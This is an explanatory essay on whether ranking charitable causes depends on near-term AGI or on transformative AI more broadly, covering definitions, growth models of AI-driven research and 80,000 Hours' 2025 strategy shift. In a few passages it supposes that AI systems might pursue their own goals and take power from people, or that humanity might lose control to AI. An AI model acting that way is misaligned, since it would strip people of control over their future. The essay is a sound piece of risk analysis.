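# Does cause prioritisation depend on near-term AGI, or is transformative AI enough?

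## What AGI, transformative AI and a crux are

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems, such as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), by how much good extra money or work would do in each. It developed largely within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Two organisations practise it on a large scale. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker that compares fields before it funds them, and 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems to inform the career advice it gives.

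Many people who think this way have shifted money and careers towards AI, often because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, within about ten years. Others hold that AI could remake society while it still lacks many human abilities, and that this prospect would justify much of the shift even if AGI never came. The disagreement is hard to follow or settle because "AGI" and "transformative AI" each have several meanings, some of them very different.

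### How funders compare causes

Donors tend to pick a cause because they already know it. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) gives the examples of a donor who supports education because of an inspiring teacher and one who supports cancer research after a relative's diagnosis. Such giving may do good, but nobody has asked whether the same money would do more elsewhere. Coefficient Giving compares causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets from others, especially other large donors. Tractability is how likely extra resources are to produce real progress.

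These criteria become a calculation once tractability has a unit. 80,000 Hours found one when it redefined "solvability", its word for tractability, as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only another 1% where progress is slow. The good that an extra dollar does is then a product of three terms:

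good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the units in the middle cancel.

In an invented example, one disease destroys two million years of healthy life a year. The world spends $500 million a year on it, and doubling that would prevent a tenth of the loss, so the extra $500 million would buy 200,000 healthy years at $2,500 each. A second disease is half as large and half as tractable. It destroys one million healthy years a year, and doubling the spending on it would prevent a twentieth of the loss. But the world spends only $10 million a year on it, so the extra $10 million would buy 50,000 healthy years at $200 each. A donor does more than twelve times as much good per dollar by fighting the second disease, even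 though it is the smaller and harder problem, because the world spends so much less on it.

Figures like these are rough, and the effect of a doubling may be a poor guide to the effect of the next dollar if progress comes in jumps. They also leave out the person who does the work, which is why 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds "personal fit" to the list. The importance of AI as a problem is harder to estimate than that of a disease, whose deaths can be looked up, because it depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and when. The forecast also affects tractability, since work that needs twenty years is of little use if the systems it concerns arrive in five.

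### What makes a question a crux

A question is a crux for a ranking if some credible answer to it would change the order. The answer has to be credible because nearly every question has some far-fetched answer that would change a ranking, such as that malaria will disappear by itself next year. Whether a question is a crux also depends on the particular ranking, which depends on a person's other beliefs. So the same question can be a crux for one donor and not for another, even when they agree about its likely answer.

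Suppose a donor scores causes in units of good per dollar. Malaria work scores 3 whatever happens in AI. AI work scores 10 if AGI arrives within ten years and 1 if it does not, and the donor thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. On average, AI work scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, so it ranks above malaria work. Near-term AGI is a crux for this donor because learning that it would not arrive within ten years would lower the score for AI work to 1 and put malaria work on top.

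Suppose a second donor accepts all these numbers except the 1. She thinks AI work would still score 4 without AGI, because less general systems could also transform society. Her average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and AI work scores above malaria whether or not AGI arrives. AGI is therefore not a crux for her, although learning that it won't arrive would lower her score for AI work by almost a third. The two donors have the same forecast but disagree about what AI work is worth without AGI, so a better forecast of AGI wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

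(The constant 3 for malaria is also an assumption. If AI is going to change what malaria work achieves, that number has to vary with the answer as well.)

A question that is not a crux for the ranking of causes can still affect how a large funder divides its budget. Large funders seldom give everything to the top cause, because returns fall as a cause receives more money. If the second donor had a billion dollars to give, she might sensibly put less of it into AI after hearing that AGI was far off, even if her ranking of causes stayed the same.

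An answer about AGI might change two rankings. One compares AI with other causes, such as global health or the welfare of farmed animals. The other compares kinds of AI work, such as research on keeping very capable general systems under human control, safeguards on specialised tools for biology, and limits on state surveillance. Either ranking can change without the other. If the second donor learned that AGI was not coming, she would still rank AI above malaria, but she could well move the research on general systems below the safeguards on biological tools. Conversely, a donor who became convinced that no kind of AI would change much this century might move all AI work below malaria and have no reason to reorder the AI work itself.

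### What Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative"

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" when Open Philanthropy was about to make risks from AI a major priority. He gave two definitions. By the first, which he called rough and conceptual, transformative AI is AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI satisfies if it meets at least one of three conditions:

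- **Science.** AI systems can fill all the necessary roles of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology, and that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- **Jobs.** AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, for more than half of the world's wages, or for both.
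- **AI-centric technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core advances so far that it becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought that anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. An observer could check only the condition about jobs at the time, by comparing what AI systems can do, and at what price, with the work people do for a living. The other two can only be judged later, because nobody can tell that a technology was the main driver of a revolution until the revolution is well under way.

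Karnofsky expected that AGI would probably meet the condition about jobs, so he thought it very likely that AGI would be transformative. But AI could also be transformative without being general, if it outdid people in a few domains that mattered enough, and he chose the broader term partly to include such cases. His examples included a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and AI that speeds up a few very important sciences but remains limited elsewhere. He also described AI that makes it cheap to interpret masses of surveillance data, though he thought whether it counted as transformative would depend on how events played out.

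The example of the few important sciences fits the rough definition better than the detailed one. The detailed definition's condition about science requires AI that can fill *every* necessary role of a human scientist without help, and such a system may be close to AGI. A system that made one science advance ten times as fast, while people still ran the laboratories and chose the problems, would fail that condition. It would still be transformative by the rough definition if the resulting technology changed the world enough. The rough definition therefore leaves more room for AI that is transformative but not general.

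Both definitions require a larger change than readers tend to assume. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To convey the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs everything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the second and third industrial revolutions. He also cautioned that when Open Philanthropy gave a probability of transformative AI by a certain year, it did not mean that all the effects would have arrived by then.

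### Three levels of transformation

Other writers soon used "transformative" in different senses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky's and one by Zhang and Dafoe both referred to the industrial revolution. Another, by Dafoe alone, referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying how radical. Horowitz defined transformative AI by its ability instead of its effect, as AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything). Meanwhile, consultancies and governments were saying that AI was already transforming finance or American life.

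Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone identified practical irreversibility as what major technological changes in history have in common. They call a change practically irreversible if even a group with the will, knowledge and resources to undo it could not do so. For example, nobody could now remove electricity from society without catastrophic loss of life, or return warfare to what it was before nuclear weapons. These changes differ in breadth, because electricity altered almost every part of daily life while nuclear technology altered a few domains, chiefly war. Changes also differ in how extreme they are, judged by whether long-run trends in wealth and well-being change course. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used irreversibility, breadth and extremity to define three levels of change.

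*Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to one domain or sector, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons had a comparable effect on war.

*Transformative AI*, used without an adverb, means AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society. It is comparable to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Economists class these as general purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement, spread widely, come to have many uses and have effects far outside their own industry. A widespread rise in productivity would be a key sign that AI had reached this level.

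*Radically transformative AI* would meet the same test, and its effects would be extreme enough to radically shift the measures of human progress or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible. The comparable past changes are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Only the radical level corresponds to what Karnofsky called transformative. The middle level shares the name but is far smaller. Electricity and the internal combustion engine date from the second industrial revolution, one of the events Muehlhauser listed to show how much larger the first industrial revolution was. One person who says "merely transformative AI" may therefore be imagining something like the electrification of the economy, while another may be imagining something like the shift from an agricultural economy to an industrial one.

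The ambiguity seriously distorts arguments about priorities, because the calculation multiplies importance by every other factor. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that larger language models, already foreseeable when they wrote, were a plausible and relatively quick path to the middle level, and they called the radical level more speculative. The ambiguity makes it easy to combine the high probability of the middle level with the enormous stakes of the radical one, which gives AI work a score that neither level supports.

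The boundaries between levels are not sharp, because a technology's level depends on its effects as much as on the technology itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put surveillance and drone swarms at the narrow level, as technologies that could permanently change policing or armed conflict even without further technical advances. Karnofsky named surveillance and autonomous weapons among the things that might drive a change as large as the industrial revolution. The two views are compatible, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that surveillance might lead to lasting authoritarianism, or weapons to an unprecedented war between great powers, and either would affect far more than a single domain.

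### Definitions of AGI

"AGI" is an older term with a more complicated history. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article about military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in any industrial or military operation that needs it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Current definitions require an AGI to be broad, but they differ on what to measure and which humans to compare it with.

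One well-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, separate performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and it has five levels above zero:

- emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- competent: at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults
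- expert: the 90th percentile
- virtuoso: the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than every human

Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches its level, and is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is superhuman and narrow. The chess computer Deep Blue is also narrow, at the virtuoso level. The chatbots of 2023 rank as "emerging AGI" because they were general but performed most tasks only at that lowest level. Many older definitions of AGI correspond roughly to "competent AGI", a system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

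Two gaps in the scheme matter for cause prioritisation. First, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a system is tested on or what share of them it has to pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, notes that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification. Second, the split into narrow and general is coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to it and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. If they are right that generality comes in degrees, whether the case for prioritising AI depends on AGI becomes a question of how much generality the case needs, and the answer may differ between risks.

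A second approach is based on the tests that psychologists give to people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and the depth ("proficiency") of its cognitive abilities. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of statistical work on ability tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. By their count, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have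 a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than its score suggests.

Burnell and colleagues give each system a profile instead of a total score. They also use ten faculties, but their list is different and includes attention, metacognition and social cognition. For each faculty, they compare the system with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system might score above the median in nine faculties and below it in one, and they expect such a system to struggle in at least some real situations.

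OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Karnofsky's condition about jobs, but it requires better performance than humans and doesn't mention cost. Morris and colleagues think this definition best matches their "virtuoso" level, two levels above "competent".

The same system could count as AGI under some of these definitions but not others. An AI that equals a well-educated adult in all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues is an AGI by their definition. But it might still draft contracts less well than the median lawyer and write software less well than the median programmer. It could then fall short of "competent AGI", and it would be even further from OpenAI's threshold. A forecast of AGI within ten years is therefore of little use to a donor unless the forecaster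 specifies which definition they mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. It leaves out physical abilities and specialised know-how, which many jobs need. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would probably satisfy the condition about jobs is therefore more likely to be right under a more demanding definition of AGI than under theirs. They also describe dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic, and AI that can plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems.

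### Where the two ideas come apart

A system can be general without transforming the world, because generality depends only on what it can do. Morris and colleagues therefore count a system as an AGI once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it. Law, cost, ethics or distrust might still keep it out of most workplaces. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make a related point about the economics of technology, which is that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions that build on it.

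Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suppose that radical transformation might come from a single human-level system, or from many separate services that together perform the majority of economically relevant tasks. Each service would be narrow in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, but together they would have much of the effect on the labour market that an AGI would. Whether this is "AI without generality" depends on whether one considers the systems individually or as a collection.

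The table classifies each AI system separately and uses "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense, so AI with an effect on the scale of electricity belongs in the right-hand column.

| | Transformative | Not transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | A system that can do most of the world's present jobs at about the cost of a human worker, and that employers adopt everywhere | A system that equals a well-educated adult in every cognitive ability but costs far more to run than the wages it would save |
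| **Not general** | A research system that surpasses scientists in a few fields only, and through them produces a technology as consequential as steam power | AlphaFold, which outdoes every scientist at predicting the shapes of proteins and has not set off a new industrial revolution |

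## The case that near-term AGI is the deciding question

For people who expect AGI soon, and expect it to be transformative, most questions about causes depend on whether that forecast is right. In a strong form, their argument runs:

1. AGI may well arrive within about ten years.
2. It could take over work that needs thought and judgement in every field, including scientific research.
3. Once AI does the research, decades of technological change could happen in a few years, especially if AI also speeds up its own development in an intelligence explosion.
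4. What happens in those years could be permanent. Humanity might die out, for example, or lose control of its future.
5. Few people work on the problem, and what they do before AGI arrives can still affect the outcome.
6. So money and careers should move towards AI now, ahead of other causes.

80,000 Hours (2026) bases its current strategy on much the same argument. It thinks AI will probably be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research and running businesses, by 2040 and potentially much sooner. Such systems could help a small group seize power or design extremely powerful weapons, or they could pursue their own goals and take power from people. Only a few thousand people work on these risks, while millions work on more conventional social problems. 80,000 Hours says it chose 2040 as a cautious date so that the text would not age quickly, not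 as its latest forecast.

Even if AGI arrives within ten years, the argument still depends heavily on the claim that AI that does research would bring decades of change in a few years. If that claim is wrong, society might adapt to AGI gradually, as it did to electricity.

### How a century of progress could fit into a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tried to estimate the size of the acceleration. William MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. He and Moorhouse use "AGI" to mean AI that reaches the "expert" level defined by Morris and colleagues, the 90th percentile of skilled adults, on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

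They start from growth rates. The research effort of human scientists grows by about 4% a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Together these gains increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year, and they cut the computation needed to run a model of a given ability roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used all these gains to run more copies of equally able models, the number of copies would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year. Counting the improvements developers make to models after the main training run would raise the figure to 75-fold.

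This growth has little effect on science as long as AI can do only a small part of a scientist's work. It becomes important at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. If the trend continued, AI would be doing 25 times as much research as humans a year after parity.

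Technology would not then improve 25 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, so ten times as many researchers make progress only about 5.6 times as fast. β is set at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth in this model settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

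A century of progress in a decade means ten times that rate, or 12.5% a year for ten years. To reach this pace at once, research effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain the pace as ideas got harder to find. In total, research effort would grow over the decade by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620. The same total progress could also come from a steadier increase, with research effort doubling every year.

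Even the conservative scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe far exceeds this. They suppose that after parity, training runs cannot get any larger and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements to its own software. Research effort by AI still grows fivefold a year, because algorithms keep improving and companies keep adding computers. Over ten years it grows ten-million-fold, enough in their model for more than three centuries of progress. An intelligence explosion would speed this up further but isn't necessary for it. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI would improve its own software at an accelerating rate.

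The weak point is the assumption that more thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. A drug trial takes months however clever its designers are, and a chemist needs a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, with so much thinking available, researchers would design each experiment far better and get more out of old data. They add that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. They also argue that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress.

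The point about averages seems the least convincing. A century of progress in mathematics and software alone would be very different from the last hundred years, which brought penicillin, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. It would also contribute less to several of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, such as new biological weapons and drone swarms, which someone has to build and test.

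In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold rise in research effort then produces growth of 19.6% a year, above the 15% needed for a tenfold acceleration. That margin is small for such a large increase, and the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions. The size of the acceleration therefore depends a great deal on how much research has to happen in sequence. But even a three- or fourfold acceleration in technology would be a large event, since it would leave governments little time to respond.

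The calculation also doesn't depend on any single system being general. Parity refers to the combined contribution of all AI systems, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect specialised tools like AlphaFold to contribute alongside more general AI researchers. AI that could do almost all the thinking in research but could not run a school or argue a case in court would produce the same acceleration. So someone might accept the claim about research while doubting that AI will soon replace human judgement in every field.

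### Why the years around AGI could be decisive

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such an acceleration by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, so it would be as if the century had run at its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

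Under such pressure, people might make bad decisions that nobody could later undo. Losing control to AI is one possibility. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a few people who control the most capable systems could seize power permanently, that a society could lock in its present values, and that governments could make rushed, bad decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Aligned AI could help with many of these problems, but some would come up before it existed, and others have solutions that are only possible beforehand. For instance, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the most.

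How much weight a donor should give to permanent outcomes is an ethical question, and it came up in discussion of a 2025 announcement by 80,000 Hours. One commenter, who worked full-time on AI, argued that preventing human extinction is a higher priority than helping animals or the global poor only if one accepts longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do. It might even require "fanaticism", a willingness to stake everything on a small chance of an enormous benefit. Others replied that AGI could kill everyone now alive, which they considered reason enough to care. Staff at 80,000 Hours thought the risks were high enough to make fanaticism unnecessary, though some concern for future people might still be needed.

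For a donor who counts only people alive today, extinction in 2035 would be a far greater loss than extinction in 2100, when most of those people will already have died. For a donor who counts every future generation, the two losses are nearly equal. Near-term AGI makes reducing the risk more urgent for both donors, but it raises the stakes mainly for the first. Whether AGI is near can therefore be the deciding question for someone who rejects longtermism even if it isn't for a longtermist.

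If AGI arrives early, the work also has less time to succeed. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, saw no credible way to make AGI safe in the time available and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop its development. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they were less pessimistic, and that their new focus included working out how to slow or pause development. If Miller is right, near-term AGI still determines which cause comes first, but the money should go to preventing AGI rather than preparing for it.

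### What 80,000 Hours changed in 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible but far from guaranteed, whereas five years earlier most of its staff would have expected it much later. It also wanted to act before laws and norms about AGI became settled. It planned to do little or no research on careers in other causes and to hold new articles unrelated to AGI to a much higher standard.

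Staff at 80,000 Hours said that about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 were about AI, and that they planned to raise the share to about 80% over the next two years. They also planned to put less effort into finding global health, animal welfare and climate change jobs for the job board. They would keep looking for jobs in biosecurity and nuclear security, because they thought both fields matter more if AGI is close. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, and continued to say that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

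80,000 Hours had put risks from AI first since 2016, long before it thought AGI by 2030 plausible enough to reorganise around. When its forecast shortened, it kept the same ranking of causes but changed how much of its effort went to the top one. Its history suggests that near-term AGI was a crux for how it divided its resources, but not for which cause it put first.

80,000 Hours has since moved the date but kept its shift towards AGI. The website version of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, contained the phrase "by 2030" through January 2026 and now has "within the next decade" instead. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it considers AGI more likely between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above one half.

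It is also unclear how far the strategy depends on AGI in the strict sense. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, told a commenter that the organisation mostly uses Google DeepMind's definition internally, but that AI might become strategically significant before it meets that definition, for example by automating AI research. A system that automated AI research but fell short of AGI would still be a reason for the shift.

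### Whether only two futures are plausible

Some people who expect AGI think only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress stalls, either because it meets a technical barrier or because governments halt it until someone knows how to make it safe. In the other, AI far more capable than people changes the world so much that today's laws, companies and political movements matter little. They rule out a lasting middle case in which AI transforms technology while institutions carry on as before. For example, a planner might expect AI to invent cheap meat substitutes while farm lobbies keep blocking them in parliament. On this view, the planner has accounted for AGI speeding up research but overlooked that it would also be better than lobbyists and legislators at their jobs.

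If they are right, AGI has to be the deciding question. If AGI arrives, the prospects of every other cause depend on how its arrival goes. The older causes keep roughly the importance they had only if AI stalls. Nobody would have reason to plan for AI that is transformative but not general, because that situation wouldn't last.

As a description of the world after AGI, this is fairly persuasive. A system that can do any cognitive job more cheaply than a person would affect legislatures and charities as well as laboratories, and anyone who predicts that it will revolutionise one and leave the others alone ought to explain why. (Institutions might survive AGI if people chose to keep them and had the power to do so, but that too needs an argument.)

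However, the conclusion about the middle case doesn't follow. The argument is about what AGI could do once it existed, which has no bearing on how long the middle period before it would last. Ruling out a long middle period would also require showing that AGI arrives soon after AI begins to transform society, or that AI cannot begin to transform society before AGI arrives. The middle period would be unstable, but unstable arrangements can last a long time. In Britain, for example, machines spun cotton for decades while people still wove most of it by hand.

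The missing premise could be that any AI able to transform society must already be AGI or close to it, since the tasks it could not do would hold everything else back. Or it could be that AI useful enough to transform society would speed up AI research and so bring AGI soon afterwards. Both are claims about economics and engineering that need their own evidence. On the second, MacAskill and Moorhouse give only roughly even odds to an accelerating loop in AI software. AGI might still follow quickly without the loop if companies could keep enlarging their training runs, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power and other resources to stop that within about a decade.

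The middle case is at least coherent. A comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described models that are of little use on their own but make workers in most office jobs much more productive. Such models could be extremely valuable without being able to do all human work. But the comment was about whether technology companies' share prices made sense, and models can justify a share price without causing a change as large as the industrial revolution. The example therefore supports a long period of very useful AI more strongly than a long period of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

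The length of the interval between transformative AI and AGI affects which careers are worth starting. A student who needs six years to become a specialist in preventing pandemics may qualify too late to address the dangers of that interval if it lasts two years, but could spend most of a career on them if it lasts twenty. Even a short interval could be important for people who are already trained, because human institutions would still be making the decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about. One critic of the 2025 shift made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, whose staff largely agreed that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

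### What evidence should reverse the shift

If an organisation changes course because it expects AGI soon, it should be able to say what would make it change back. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours commit to such conditions in advance. It could promise, for example, to return to a broader focus if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had not passed a stated test by 2030. Such a promise would reassure people who work on other causes that a temporary emergency would not permanently change the movement.

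80,000 Hours had already said in the announcement that it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the course of AI, and that its threshold for changing direction would be reasonably high. Another commenter asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI levelled off at an impressive but clearly not transformative level. Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme, replied for 80,000 Hours that its reputation might well suffer. Koehler said that scenario would be bad for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and expected still to think it had been right to state its uncertain views openly. This is a fair defence of making the bet, but it doesn't settle when 80,000 Hours should abandon it.

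Choosing a trigger is hard because a missed date can be weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, a 35% chance between 2030 and 2035, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. (The numbers are invented, but they fit the footnote in which 80,000 Hours revised its date.) If 2030 comes without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance of AGI in the next five years rises to 35 ÷ 70, or 50%. The forecaster then has more reason to hurry than before. If progress had also slowed, and the forecaster had moved 25 of the 35 points for the early 2030s to later dates, the chance would be only 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%. Because the estimate depends so much on evidence about the pace of progress, untanglerfish was right to suggest investment and test results as triggers instead of the absence of AGI alone.

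However, a test has to measure the right thing. The 2025 announcement cited forecasts from the website Metaculus, where the question about AGI depends on whether AI can do a few tasks, such as answering exam-style questions, coding and assembling a model car. A commenter objected that AI could pass all of these and still be unable to replace an office worker, whose projects last for weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said that 80,000 Hours had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. An organisation that tied its strategy to such a test might keep that strategy because of a result that was little evidence about AGI.

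A later critic complained that 80,000 Hours now behaved as if it had finished comparing causes. Koehler answered that the analysis "is not done", and that helping AGI go well is a proxy for doing good, as career changes in general had been before. For example, Koehler said, Bowerman had recently spent several weeks on whether coups by people using AI, the welfare of digital minds or catastrophic misalignment most needed more people. But all three are problems within AI, and the critic was also complaining about how AI is compared with other causes.

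80,000 Hours says in its 2026 strategy that its priorities would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem, but it doesn't specify a date, sum or test for deciding this. It put AI first for years without expecting AGI by 2030, so a later date for AGI alone probably wouldn't change its mind. A later date would still be a reason to bring back some of the work on other causes that it cut in 2025.

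## The case that transformative AI is enough

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016 without tying the decision to AGI. Karnofsky gave two reasons for using the broader term "transformative AI". AI that excelled in only a few domains might have different benefits and risks from those of superintelligence, but these could still be large enough to deserve a funder's attention. He also thought there were many paths to transformative AI, some of which did not involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. Some paths would therefore remain open even if nobody built AGI.

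Partly because he saw several paths to transformative AI, Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. Without this view, he wrote, AI would "probably still be a focus area", but it would have ranked lower. So Open Philanthropy's ranking of the cause depended on a near-term forecast of *transformative* AI, but its decision to fund the cause at all probably did not.

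Karnofsky's forecast relied less on the narrower paths than one might expect. He drew heavily on long discussions with a few young AI researchers, who were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. He came away with the impression that progress on a fairly small number of problems might bring AI to human level or beyond in many domains, which is a path to something close to AGI. He gave no separate probability for AI that transforms the world without being general.

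### A weaker forecast

Karnofsky also cited a survey of leading AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date they gave for a 10% chance of it was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky had serious doubts about such surveys, but he noted that high-level machine intelligence was mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI. If the researchers were right, transformative AI had to be at least about as likely.

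The same reasoning applies to AGI, provided that nearly all AGI would be transformative:

chance of transformative AI = (chance of AGI × chance that AGI is transformative) + (chance of no AGI × chance that AI is transformative anyway)

Suppose a donor thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within some period and a 95% chance of transforming society if it does. The chance of transformation through AGI is then 28.5%. If the donor also thinks less general AI has a 10% chance of transforming society when AGI doesn't arrive, that adds 7 percentage points, for a total of 35.5%. A donor whose priorities depend only on transformation can therefore be right that AI will transform society even if AGI doesn't arrive.

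How much safer this makes the case depends on the last number in the formula, the chance that AI transforms society if AGI doesn't arrive. At 50% the total would be 63.5%, and at zero it would be slightly lower than the forecast of AGI. The broader term therefore doesn't make the case any safer for people who think only AGI could transform society.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues that the last number is well above zero. It says AI could transform society without reaching "virtuoso" or "superhuman", the two highest levels in Google DeepMind's scheme, and that a set of narrow systems might be enough. But it expects that "competent" AGI, which matches the median skilled adult, would probably transform society, and many people would call that AGI. Its argument is therefore better evidence that transformation doesn't require superhuman AI than that it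 doesn't require general AI. The group's definition of transformative AI is also looser than Karnofsky's, since it covers changes on the scale of electricity.

The formula also assumes that both forecasts have the same deadline. Convergence Analysis points out that AI may transform society some time after companies develop it, because people have to adopt it first. If AGI arrived in 2034 but took until 2040 to transform the economy, a forecast of AGI within ten years would be right, but a forecast of transformation by the same deadline would be wrong.

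Forecasts of transformative AI have become much bolder since 2016. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038, only two years after Karnofsky's 20-year window closes, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. However, Ord is forecasting AI that both could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A collection of specialised research tools might double the rate of progress, but it could hardly take over the world. His median is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI could transform society without being general.

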